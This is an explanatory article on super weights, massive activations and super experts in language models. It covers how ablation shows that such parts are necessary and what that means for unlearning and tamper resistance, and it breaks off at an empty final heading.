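# Tiny critical components in neural networks and what they mean for safety interventions

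## How ablation finds critical parts, and what it can show

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, hold what it learned in training. To find out what part of the network does, researchers often switch that part off, usually by setting it to zero, and see what stops working. They call this ablation. Permanently setting chosen weights to zero, mostly to make a model smaller, is called pruning.

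The two practices have produced results that are hard to reconcile. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single weight in Llama-7B whose deletion makes the model write gibberish. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights. Yet in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted half the weights in the same model's linear layers, which hold around 99% of the total, and the model still worked, though somewhat less well.

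Ablating one part of a network can destroy an ability. Whether this shows that the ability is located in that part depends on how the network fits together and on what ablation does to it. The question matters for safety because developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or make a safeguard hard to remove, and both tasks seem to require knowing where the knowledge or safeguard is.

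### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-7B). Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and each of its entries is a channel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

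h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of block in each layer. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a number that an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, and every block in between can use it.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns proportions that sum to one to that token and the ones before it, then adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Feed-forward blocks (the MLP in the formula) work on each token separately. In Llama models, two matrices, the gate and up projections, each expand the token's vector, to 11,008 entries in Llama-7B. The block passes the gate projection's output through a nonlinear function, then multiplies it entry by entry with the up projection's output.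 Each entry of the resulting vector is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A third matrix, the down projection, shrinks this vector to 4,096 entries, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. Each of the 45 million weights in a layer's down projection therefore sets how much one neuron adds to one channel.

A normalisation step rescales the stream before it enters a block. Llama models divide the vector by its root-mean-square size, so a single large entry shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries, all equal to 1 except for one that equals 1,000, its root-mean-square size is about 15.7, and normalisation reduces the ordinary entries to 0.064. Deleting the large entry raises the normalised value of every other entry to 1, about sixteen times higher.

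Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. The calculation takes the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

A perplexity of 6 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Llama-7B has a perplexity of about 5.7 on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Removing half of its linear-layer weights raises its perplexity to 7.26, while removing the one critical weight raises it to 1,211.

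The damage from deleting half of a network's weights depends greatly on which half is deleted. When Sun and colleagues deleted the smallest weights, perplexity rose to 17.29. When they instead scored each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, and deleted the lowest-scoring half, perplexity was 7.26. This score favors keeping a weight of 0.1 on an input of 100, which contributes 10, over a weight of 2 on an input of 1, which contributes only 2.

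Other models can also do without many of their weights, but the number varies. *SparseGPT* (2023) reported the first one-step pruning of very large models, removing 50 to 60% of the weights from OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B with minor loss. Pruning does more damage to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. When *OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) removed half its weights by several good methods, perplexity rose from 5.84 to between 9.27 and 9.64. Larger models tend to lose less accuracy. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), which removes whole structures rather than scattered weights, 50% pruning lowered average accuracy by under six points in Qwen3-32B (72.12 to 66.48) and by nearly eighteen in Qwen3-4B (65.38 to 47.63).

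Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than was used to train it originally. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes an original weight matrix W and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, yet it can still shift every entry of the matrix. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, used such corrections to train the equivalent of 0.16% of the parameters of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and raised its accuracy on a set of school science questions from about 61% to 67%. Because this kind of retraining takes little compute, anyone who claims to have permanently removed an ability from a model has to consider whether retraining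 might restore it.

### Switching a part off

Zero ablation sets a part's output, or a single weight, to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of inputs. The two methods can rate the same neuron very differently and both be correct. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 50 and stays between 49 and 51 on every input. Mean ablation removes only this variation, which is all the information the neuron carries about a particular input. Zero ablation also removes the constant 50. If later layers depend on that constant, mean ablation will rate the neuron as unimportant, while zero ablation may rate it as vital.

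*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a part of a network. Training adjusts later layers to the values that earlier layers actually produce, which may never include zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the resulting damage into two components. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value acting as a signal itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that no training example produced.

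To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a part's output. Like zero, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra harm from zero must come from spoofing. They tested it on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2-small, an early and much-studied model, using sentences where the model must supply the right one of two names. For the median part, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the loss from zero ablation there came from spoofing. This result covers one narrow task in one small model, and the mean is not always less harmful than zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean.

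Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. After a deletion, other parts of the network often seem to compensate, an effect known as self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simple account of it in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four models judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect, and gradually reduced the signal in those neurons. Of 81 downstream units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the signal, even in the intact model. If a neuron adds 10 to the right answer's score and a downstream unit subtracts 3 in response, deleting the neuron lowers the score by only 7, as if another part had made up the missing 3. On this account, zero and mean ablation change the signal by uncontrolled amounts, so two studies that each report "ablating"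 a part may have done quite different things to it.

### Four different claims

Ablation results tend to slide from one claim to another. Four are worth keeping apart.

A part is *necessary* for an ability if the ability fails without it. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before, so a score of 1 means total loss. They also ask for specificity, which a researcher checks by running the same ablation on unrelated tasks. If removing a part stops a model from producing any text, that part will score close to 1 on every task, including French grammar and bomb-making, so its bomb-making score alone could wrongly suggest that the part is specific to bomb-making.

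A part is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour with everything else neutralised. This is a much stronger requirement than necessity, and small sets of weights rarely meet it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that keeping only the harm-related weights it identifies and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse. In a looser sense, a part is sufficient if restoring it to an otherwise disturbed network brings the behaviour back. A part can be sufficient in this sense without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks with several carriers of the same signal, in which restoring any one carrier is enough to recover the behaviour and deleting any one has no effect.

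A part *stores* an ability if it holds the content that distinguishes that ability from others. Changing that content should make the model give a different answer, not merely a worse one. Deleting a part cannot show that it stores an ability, because the observed effect is the same whether the deletion removed the content or something the content needs to have any effect.

Finally, a part is *irreplaceable* if further training cannot restore the ability without it. Ablation tests a frozen network, so only retraining can show this. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in Llama-7B, then fine-tuned the model while holding the deleted weights at zero. Twelve hours of LoRA fine-tuning on one GPU lowered perplexity from 7.26 to 6.84. Three days of full fine-tuning on four GPUs lowered it to 5.98, close to the original 5.68, which means the remaining weights had learned to make up for most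 of the loss.

An ablation that changes behaviour on the tested prompts shows that the intervention has that effect, but not that the ablated part is the behaviour's only source. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a term from causal inference and call this a question of identifiability, because several explanations fit the same evidence.

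### A network with a volume control

A network of three weights is enough to pull the claims apart. Let

f(x) = g(w1x1 + w2x2), with g = 0.5, w1 = 4 and w2 = 6.

The input x1 is 1 when the text contains a particular question and 0 otherwise, and x2 indicates a second question in the same way. The correct output is 2 for the first question, 3 for the second and 5 for both. The weight g is a gain that multiplies everything.

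| Input (x1, x2) | Intact | g set to 0 | w1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who tested only the first question would find g and w1 equally necessary, with a score of 1 each. On the second question, g scores 1 again but w1 scores 0. By this measure g is the most important number in the network, yet it holds nothing specific to either question. It sets a common scale, and the difference between the answers 2 and 3 comes from w1 and w2. Keeping g and zeroing the other two weights makes every output 0, so g is not sufficient to produce either answer.

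Retraining also works differently after each ablation. Suppose g has been zeroed and someone then trains only g, by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.05 and the first question with its right answer as the only example. The first gradient is (0 − 2) × 4 = −8, so g moves to 0.4. The next two steps take it to 0.48 and 0.496. The output for the second question rises from 0 to 2.4, then 2.88, then 2.98, even though that question was not in the training data, because w2 still held its answer. If w1 is zeroed instead, training on the second question cannot restore the answer to the first. The network has to be trained on the first question and its answer again, and it then learns the answer from the new data rather than recovering it from the remaining weights.

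Fixing the gain g doesn't prevent training from restoring the right outputs either. If someone fixes g at 0.1, training can move w1 to 20 and w2 to 30, and every output is right again. If someone fixes it at exactly 0, no change to w1 or w2 helps, but a transformer has many parallel routes into the same residual stream. If the toy model also has one such route, v1x1 + v2x2 with both weights starting at zero, training can set v1 to 2 and v2 to 3 and produce the right outputs without using g. This last repair needs more training data than raising g again, because it requires examples of both questions.

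A weight in a real transformer can serve several purposes at once, some more than others, so it is usually unclear whether a critical part is more like g or more like w1. Finding out requires experiments on the particular model.

### What hangs on the distinction

Barez and colleagues warn that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour, and even confirming it by intervention, does not guarantee control over that behaviour. This limitation comes up in four practical questions for safety work.

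Unlearning means trying to remove certain knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If a developer disables some weights and the model stops answering questions about it, the knowledge may be gone, or a little fine-tuning may bring it back.

Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Can a developer make a safeguard last by tying it to parts the model cannot do without, or can someone with the weights retrain the model to bypass them?

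Model editing directly changes a few weights to correct a stored fact, such as who a country's president is after an election. Can it do this without disturbing a shared part that the rest of the model depends on?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If deleting a small set of weights is enough to end this refusal, does that show that the training changed the model only superficially?

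## The super weight in Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues call the weight they deleted from Llama-7B a super weight. It is in the down projection of the model's third layer (layer 2, counting from zero) and connects neuron 7,003 to channel 3,968.

Researchers already knew that a few unusually large numbers matter a great deal in transformers. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) showed that outlier weights emerge early in the training of BERT, an older model from Google, and that disabling them significantly damages the model. Later work on compression narrowed the essential outliers to as little as 0.01% of a model's weights, which is still 700,000 weights in a model with seven billion.

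### Finding it in one pass

For token i, a down projection's output in channel j is a sum over all the layer's neurons, 11,008 of them in Llama-7B:

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

where X_ik is the activation of neuron k, and W_jk is the weight from neuron k to channel j. Normally, thousands of these terms contribute to the sum. But if one very large activation meets a large weight, their product swamps the rest, and Y_ij is roughly X_ik W_jk. Suppose that an activation of 400 meets a weight of 2, and that the other 11,007 terms are each about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The large term contributes 800, and all the others together contribute about 1.

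Matching spikes at the input and output of a down projection therefore point to a single weight. Yu and colleagues ran Llama-7B once on one prompt and recorded the largest value entering and leaving each layer's down projection. Both values jumped in layer 2. The position of the input spike gave the weight's neuron, and that of the output spike gave its channel. To look for further super weights, they set the weight to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. The method requires no test data or training.

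The output spike, called a super activation, is a massive activation, meaning an internal value far larger than typical ones. It stays in the residual stream at the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%, which confirms that the weight produces most of it. The search can only find weights that produce such spikes, so it would miss a weight that was critical for some other reason.

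### What the deletion does

Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-7B on seven standard tests and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Six of the tests are multiple choice, and in the seventh, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tests (%) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 73.51 | 5.67 |
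| Super weight deleted | 35.14 | 0.52 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights deleted | 69.22 | 69.88 | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted, super activation restored | 50.09 | 12.79 | 721 |

Deleting one weight halved the average accuracy, while deleting 7,000 others, some of them larger, lowered it by less than a point. Accuracy fell to about zero only on LAMBADA, although the paper's introduction states that accuracy "effectively plummets to zero". The damaged model's average across the seven tests was still slightly above the roughly 29% expected from random answers.

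Deleting the weight hurt performance on every test, which shows that the weight is necessary but not what it does. To narrow this down, Yu and colleagues deleted the weight and then manually restored the super activation in the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss presumably comes from the weight's effect on other tokens, since it multiplies the activation of neuron 7,003 at every token, not only where the spike occurs.

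The 42% is probably too high. Two of the seven restored scores, 56.93 on HellaSwag and 70.01 on Winogrande, match the intact model's scores to two decimal places, which would be surprising in a model whose perplexity is still 721. On the other five tests, the model recovered about 31% of the drop in score, and on the logarithm of perplexity it recovered only about 10%. The super activation clearly explains part of the damage, but it may explain less than 42% of it.

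They also multiplied the super weight by various factors up to 3. The best factor raised Llama-7B's average accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51%, which could easily be luck, because they picked the factor by its score on the same tests. Even tripling the weight kept accuracy within about a point of the original. This suggests that the weight doesn't simply scale all the network's outputs, and that it has to be large but doesn't need a particular value. It is therefore hard to see how the weight could store detailed knowledge, since changing a stored value should change the answers.

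Without the super weight, the model's predictions shift toward stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. When Yu and colleagues gave the intact model the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", it predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

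*The Super Weight*, Apple's shorter account of the work done there, takes this as a sign that super weights play a critical role in determining which meaningful words a model produces. But a model that can no longer use the context can rely on little except how common each word is, so it will favour common words whatever caused the damage. The experiments do not distinguish between a special role in suppressing stopwords and a general breakdown.

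### Protecting it during compression

The finding has a practical use in quantisation, which makes models smaller by rounding their numbers to a limited set of levels. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the weights in a block run from −0.1 to 0.1, the levels can be 0.013 apart. If the block also contains a weight of 1.9, the same 16 levels have to cover a range of 2, so they are 0.133 apart. Each ordinary weight then rounds to one of two values.

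Clipping an outlier before rounding allows finer spacing between the rounded values, but if the outlier is a super weight, clipping it ruins the model. Yu and colleagues clip the outliers, round everything, and then restore the super weight at higher precision. They treat super activations in much the same way. When they rounded Llama-7B's weights and activations to 8 bits with the simplest method, its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 5.83. Preserving the super activation reduced it to 5.74. SmoothQuant, an established method that rescales every channel and needs sample data, achieved 5.71. The benefit of preserving the super activation was larger in OLMo-7B, where perplexity fell from 8.70 to 7.80, compared with 7.51 before rounding. It was negligible in Mistral-7B (5.32 to 5.31) and Llama-2-7B (5.58 to 5.57), although both models also have a super weight.

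Other engineers had been protecting the super weight without knowing it. AWQ, a popular quantisation method, searches for the weights that most need precision and scales them up before rounding. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12. Another method, SqueezeLLM, stores the most extreme 0.05% of weights at higher precision, and these weights always included the super weights.

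*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes how faults in a graphics chip can silently corrupt a model's output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found mislabelled weights in a widely used public suite of models by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. Both problems make integrity checks on weights worthwhile. These checks need not cover every layer, since *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that checksums on selected layers recover most of the accuracy lost to chip faults.

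### Super weights in other models

Yu and colleagues list super weights in nine models, with between one and six in each, all in down projections. They describe super weights as always being in an early layer, but their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. Super weights in the same model often write to the same channel, as all four in OLMo-7B do. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't move them. The chat version of Llama-2-7B and the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B have super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

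In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models, using coordinates that they credit to the original work.

| Model | Weights deleted | WikiText perplexity, before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
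| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Unlike the other models, OLMo-7B still answered most of the questions correctly even though its perplexity rose enormously. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that picking the likeliest of four answers is easier than writing text, so this ability can survive considerable damage. They also deleted only two of the four super weights that the original paper lists for this model, which may have preserved some accuracy.

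Other researchers can reproduce the collapse, but it is less clear whether newer models have super weights. Subramanian and colleagues deleted two weights from each of five more models (the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the 3-billion and 1-billion versions of Llama 3.2, and one model each from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 series) and found no measurable effect. They conclude in their abstract that the damage from deleting super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

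That conclusion doesn't follow, because Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights in these five models by a different rule, taking the largest ones instead of looking for matching activation spikes. The original experiment had already shown that this rule fails, since thousands of Llama-7B's largest weights turned out to be expendable. A weight can produce a super activation only if its neuron is also extremely active, which can't be inferred from the weight's size. In an appendix, they partly acknowledge the problem, writing that the spike method may catch critical positions that a ranking by magnitude misses.

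Other work on recent models also suggests that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error responds to a small change in that weight. Deleting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores brought Llama-3.2-3B close to zero on most of the paper's tests, while deleting the same number of the model's largest weights did far less harm. Most of the extreme-scoring weights are in the last layers, and it took many of them to break the model, so they are not super weights in the original sense.

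*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling four neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3.2-3B, raised its perplexity from 13.36 to about 379,000. Some newer models may be less fragile, however. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the most active channel from two models of similar size and tested them on school maths problems. LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, collapsed completely, but Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 4% of its accuracy. No single channel dominates in Llama-3.1-8B, and the most active one changes from layer to layer.

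Running the original one-pass search on the five newer models, and deleting whatever it finds, would be a cheap way to answer the question.

### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adjusting only the few weights that matter most is an efficient way to teach a model something new. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in OLMo-1B on school science questions and froze the rest of the model. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, no better than guessing, however many weights they trained. Training the adjacent entries in each matrix as well, up to 36,864 weights in total, did not help. There was little reason to expect it to, because the order of neurons in a matrix is arbitrary and neighbouring entries are not specially related. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the down projections, accuracy rose to 64.18%, though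 they ran this comparison only once.

Subramanian and colleagues describe the weights they chose as super weights, but almost none of them can be. The original paper lists two super weights for OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues ran their own search on 1,000 samples of text and found 58 positions that ever produced one of the largest spikes, nine of which did so every time. Even if all 58 were super weights, at least 42 of the 100 weights in the smallest set would not be, and neither would more than 99% of the 8,192 in the largest. They say in their methods section that they ranked weights by magnitude, but in their limitations section that they used the published coordinates. Those coordinates identify only two weights, so they must have chosen most of the weights by magnitude.

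The experiment does show that training only a model's largest weights can wreck it. Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient and a large update, which makes the next activation larger still. They present this as an explanation, not a proof, and their use of the AdamW optimiser makes it less convincing. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so a large gradient does not by itself cause a large step. Changes to the super weights themselves are also unlikely to explain the damage, because training altered the selected weights by 8% on average and 31% at most, whereas tripling Llama-7B's super weight hardly harmed the model.

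LoRA fine-tuning of OLMo-1B's attention weights improved its answers while leaving every down projection, where the super weights are, untouched. So a model can learn new behaviour without any change to its super weights.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama-7B is a dense model, in which every token passes through every weight. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, which replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One might expect this to make the model less dependent on any single component, because no expert handles every token.

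Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 6,144 experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that deleting three of them makes the model write repetitive, uninformative text. They located these "super experts" with a method similar to the one used for super weights, by looking for extreme values at the output of each expert's down projection. The three in Qwen3 reached 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest expert reached 63.5. They sit in three consecutive early layers, and each adds to the same massive activation. Deleting all three removed that activation completely.

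Deleting the three super experts in Qwen3, which hold about 14 million weights between them, lowered average accuracy on nine tests from 70.22% to 55.00% and raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86. Deleting three random experts changed almost nothing. Mixtral-8x7B has one super expert out of 256, and deleting it lowered the model's average from 67.84% to 49.38%. These losses are serious, but milder than the near-total collapse of Llama-7B after the removal of a single weight, even though an expert is much larger.

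DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, fared far worse. When Su and colleagues deleted its ten super experts, its average on five hard tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 75.64% to 1.81%, but its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. This is probably because perplexity measures one prediction at a time on text that someone else wrote. A model solving a hard problem has to build on thousands of its own tokens, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the rest. A deletion that raises perplexity only modestly, and so appears to leave "general ability" intact, can therefore still remove a whole ability.

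In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for individual super weights in mixture-of-experts models. All of those in this small test showed matching spikes, which yielded candidate weights, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text when Wesel deleted them. Its three super weights are in the three super experts that Su and colleagues had identified, so deleting one weight in each expert is enough to cause this failure.

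Wesel also found that searching with a single pass can produce false candidates. Some spikes appeared with the original paper's demonstration prompt but vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. The spikes were more consistent in dense OLMo-1B, where nine positions spiked on all 1,000 samples. A spike is best treated as a candidate that a researcher still has to confirm by deleting the weight.

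Wesel suggests that Qwen3 differs because of how it was trained. Developers of these models usually penalise the router for sending too many tokens to the same expert. Qwen3's developers applied this penalty across a large batch of text at once, which lets experts specialise more and may leave the model with no backup for some of them. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require training large models both ways.

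The studies differ in their findings on attention sinks, the tokens (usually the first) that receive much of the attention regardless of their content. Su and colleagues found that deleting super experts destroys these sinks, and Wesel saw attention to the first token fall in Qwen3. Yu and colleagues had expected the same in their dense models, but the sinks remained after they deleted the super weights, even though the models no longer worked.

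### Repairing the damage

All of these deletions left the rest of the network frozen. *Superweight Surgery*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repair the damage. Its author deleted one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, which raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. Given the prompt "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model produced "the ocean" and then began to repeat itself.

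The author then froze the whole model and trained a small patch to correct the weights that feed channel 1,764, where the deleted weight had written. OLMo-1B has 8,192 such weights in that layer, out of more than a billion in the model. After 400 short training steps on a laptop without a graphics chip, perplexity fell to 25.2. Measured in log perplexity, the patch reversed 92.7% of the damage, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

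The patch spread the repair over dozens of entries rather than just restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries significantly reduced performance. Other neurons had taken over the role of neuron 1,710, which the deleted weight had connected to the channel. So the super weight was necessary in the frozen model, but it was easy to replace. This suggests that deleting a model's super weight may not disable the model permanently.

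The test was a single experiment by one person on a small model, and the author reports perplexity and a few sample answers but no benchmark scores. The training used the intact model as a teacher, adjusting the patch until the damaged model's predictions matched the original's. Someone without an intact copy would have to train on ordinary text, which might take longer or work less well.

*Superweight Surgery* also reports that the deletion most disturbed predictions around words such as "lobster", "crab" and "North Sea", and tentatively suggests that the weight is crucial for a marine concept. This is thin evidence for inferring that the weight stores a concept because predictions fail without it. The standard WikiText validation set opens with an article about the European lobster, so a short sample from there would be full of such words whatever the deleted weight did.

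It is unclear how much the repaired route differs from the original. The patch used new neurons but still wrote to channel 1,764, so it may have rebuilt the same super activation from other sources. Measuring that channel before and after the repair would show whether the repaired model still produces the large value or works without it.

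## Massive activations on the first token

Deleting Llama-7B's super weight removes most of one very large activation that the network otherwise carries from an early layer almost to its end. Most language models have similar activations, usually on the first token of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and roughly defined it as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

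Llama-2-7B had at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values in the residual stream for a short text. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2 across all the values. The four sat in two channels, 1,415 and 2,533, on two tokens: the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after the second of the model's 32 layers and barely changed until layer 30. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token had them.

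### A constant the model cannot lose

These spikes hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To test how the model uses the spikes, Mingjie Sun and colleagues either set them to zero or fixed them at their average in the layer where they first appear.

| Change to the spikes | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy (%) | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy (%) |
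|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score about 40%, so zeroing four massive activations left Llama-2-7B no better than chance. Zeroing four ordinary values did not lower accuracy.

So the model depends on a large constant in these positions but not on the small variations around it. Because the same value can be used for every text, it cannot encode what distinguishes one answer from another. Much like the gain g in the toy network, the spikes are necessary for almost everything the model does but store none of the content.

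### How an early layer makes the spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the constant arises and what later layers do with it, mainly in Llama-2-7B.

The spike starts in a feed-forward block, where each neuron multiplies a gate reading and an up reading of the same normalised input vector h. The nonlinear function on the gate reading, called SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that for spike tokens in Llama-2-7B this function changes little, so they left it out. The block's output in channel k is then roughly

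y_k ≈ Σ_i W_ki (g_i · h)(u_i · h)

where g_i and u_i are neuron i's rows in the gate and up projections, and W_ki is the down-projection weight from neuron i to channel k. Every term multiplies h by itself, so doubling the input quadruples the output. In the few channels that spike, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of this sum:

y_k ≈ λ (s · h)²

The vector s has length 1, and λ sets the strength of the amplification. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, where d is its number of entries, so the output also equals λ d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. If d is 4,096 and λ is 0.8, a token whose cosine with s is 0.9 produces an output of about 2,650. For a token pointing in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages 0.8.

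This explains how one weight can matter so much. The amplification λ is large when a neuron's gate and up rows point in the same direction and its down-projection weight is large. The down-projection weight multiplies the neuron's activation, so setting it to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution to the channel. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B connects neuron 7,890 to channel 2,533, which is one of the two spike channels.

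The first token triggers the amplifier because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same transformation to it whatever the text, and this turns it towards s. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues put each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 31,887 of them spiked, and most of the rest were rare characters that the model had hardly seen in training. Vocabulary items rarely spiked later in a text. Full stops and line breaks reach the trigger direction in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in several early heads.

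The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle blocks, because the values those blocks add to the spike's channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding a value of about the same size and opposite sign. Llama-2-7B, which has 64 blocks if each layer counts as two, creates its spike in block 4 and cancels it in block 62.

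### What normalisation does to the spike

Each block in between receives the spike only after normalisation. In a four-channel example of the effect, token A starts with the vector (1, −1, 2, 1) and token B with (1, −1, −1, 2). Both then get the same spikes, 1,000 in the first channel and −600 in the second.

| State of the first two channels | Token A after normalisation | Token B after normalisation |
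|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values (1, −1) | (0.76, −0.76, 1.51, 0.76) | (0.76, −0.76, −0.76, 1.51) |
| Spikes (1,000, −600) | (1.71, −1.03, 0.00, 0.00) | (1.71, −1.03, 0.00, 0.00) |
| Spikes set to zero | (0.00, 0.00, 1.79, 0.89) | (0.00, 0.00, −0.89, 1.79) |

With the spikes in place, both tokens have a root-mean-square size of about 583. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between them to almost nothing. The spike channels keep nearly the same ratio to one another on every text, so later blocks always receive almost the same vector. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between different spike tokens approaches 1 once the spike has formed. Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe this vector as an implicit parameter of the model because it behaves like a learned constant, even though the network recomputes it for each text.

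The last row suggests why zeroing is so destructive. Zeroing removes the constant and also makes the ordinary channels about 500 times larger. Later layers then receive detailed content about one token in a position where they always received the same vector during training. This would be a case of what Li and Janson call spoofing, and it fits the finding that replacing the spikes with their mean does no damage.

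The arithmetic may also explain why attention sinks survived in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where deleting the super weight shrank the spike by 75%. If both spikes in the example shrink by 75%, token A normalises to (1.71, −1.03, 0.01, 0.01), so later blocks would receive nearly the same normalised input for that token as before. If so, much of the collapse must come from something else, such as the super weight's effect on other tokens.

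### From spike to sink

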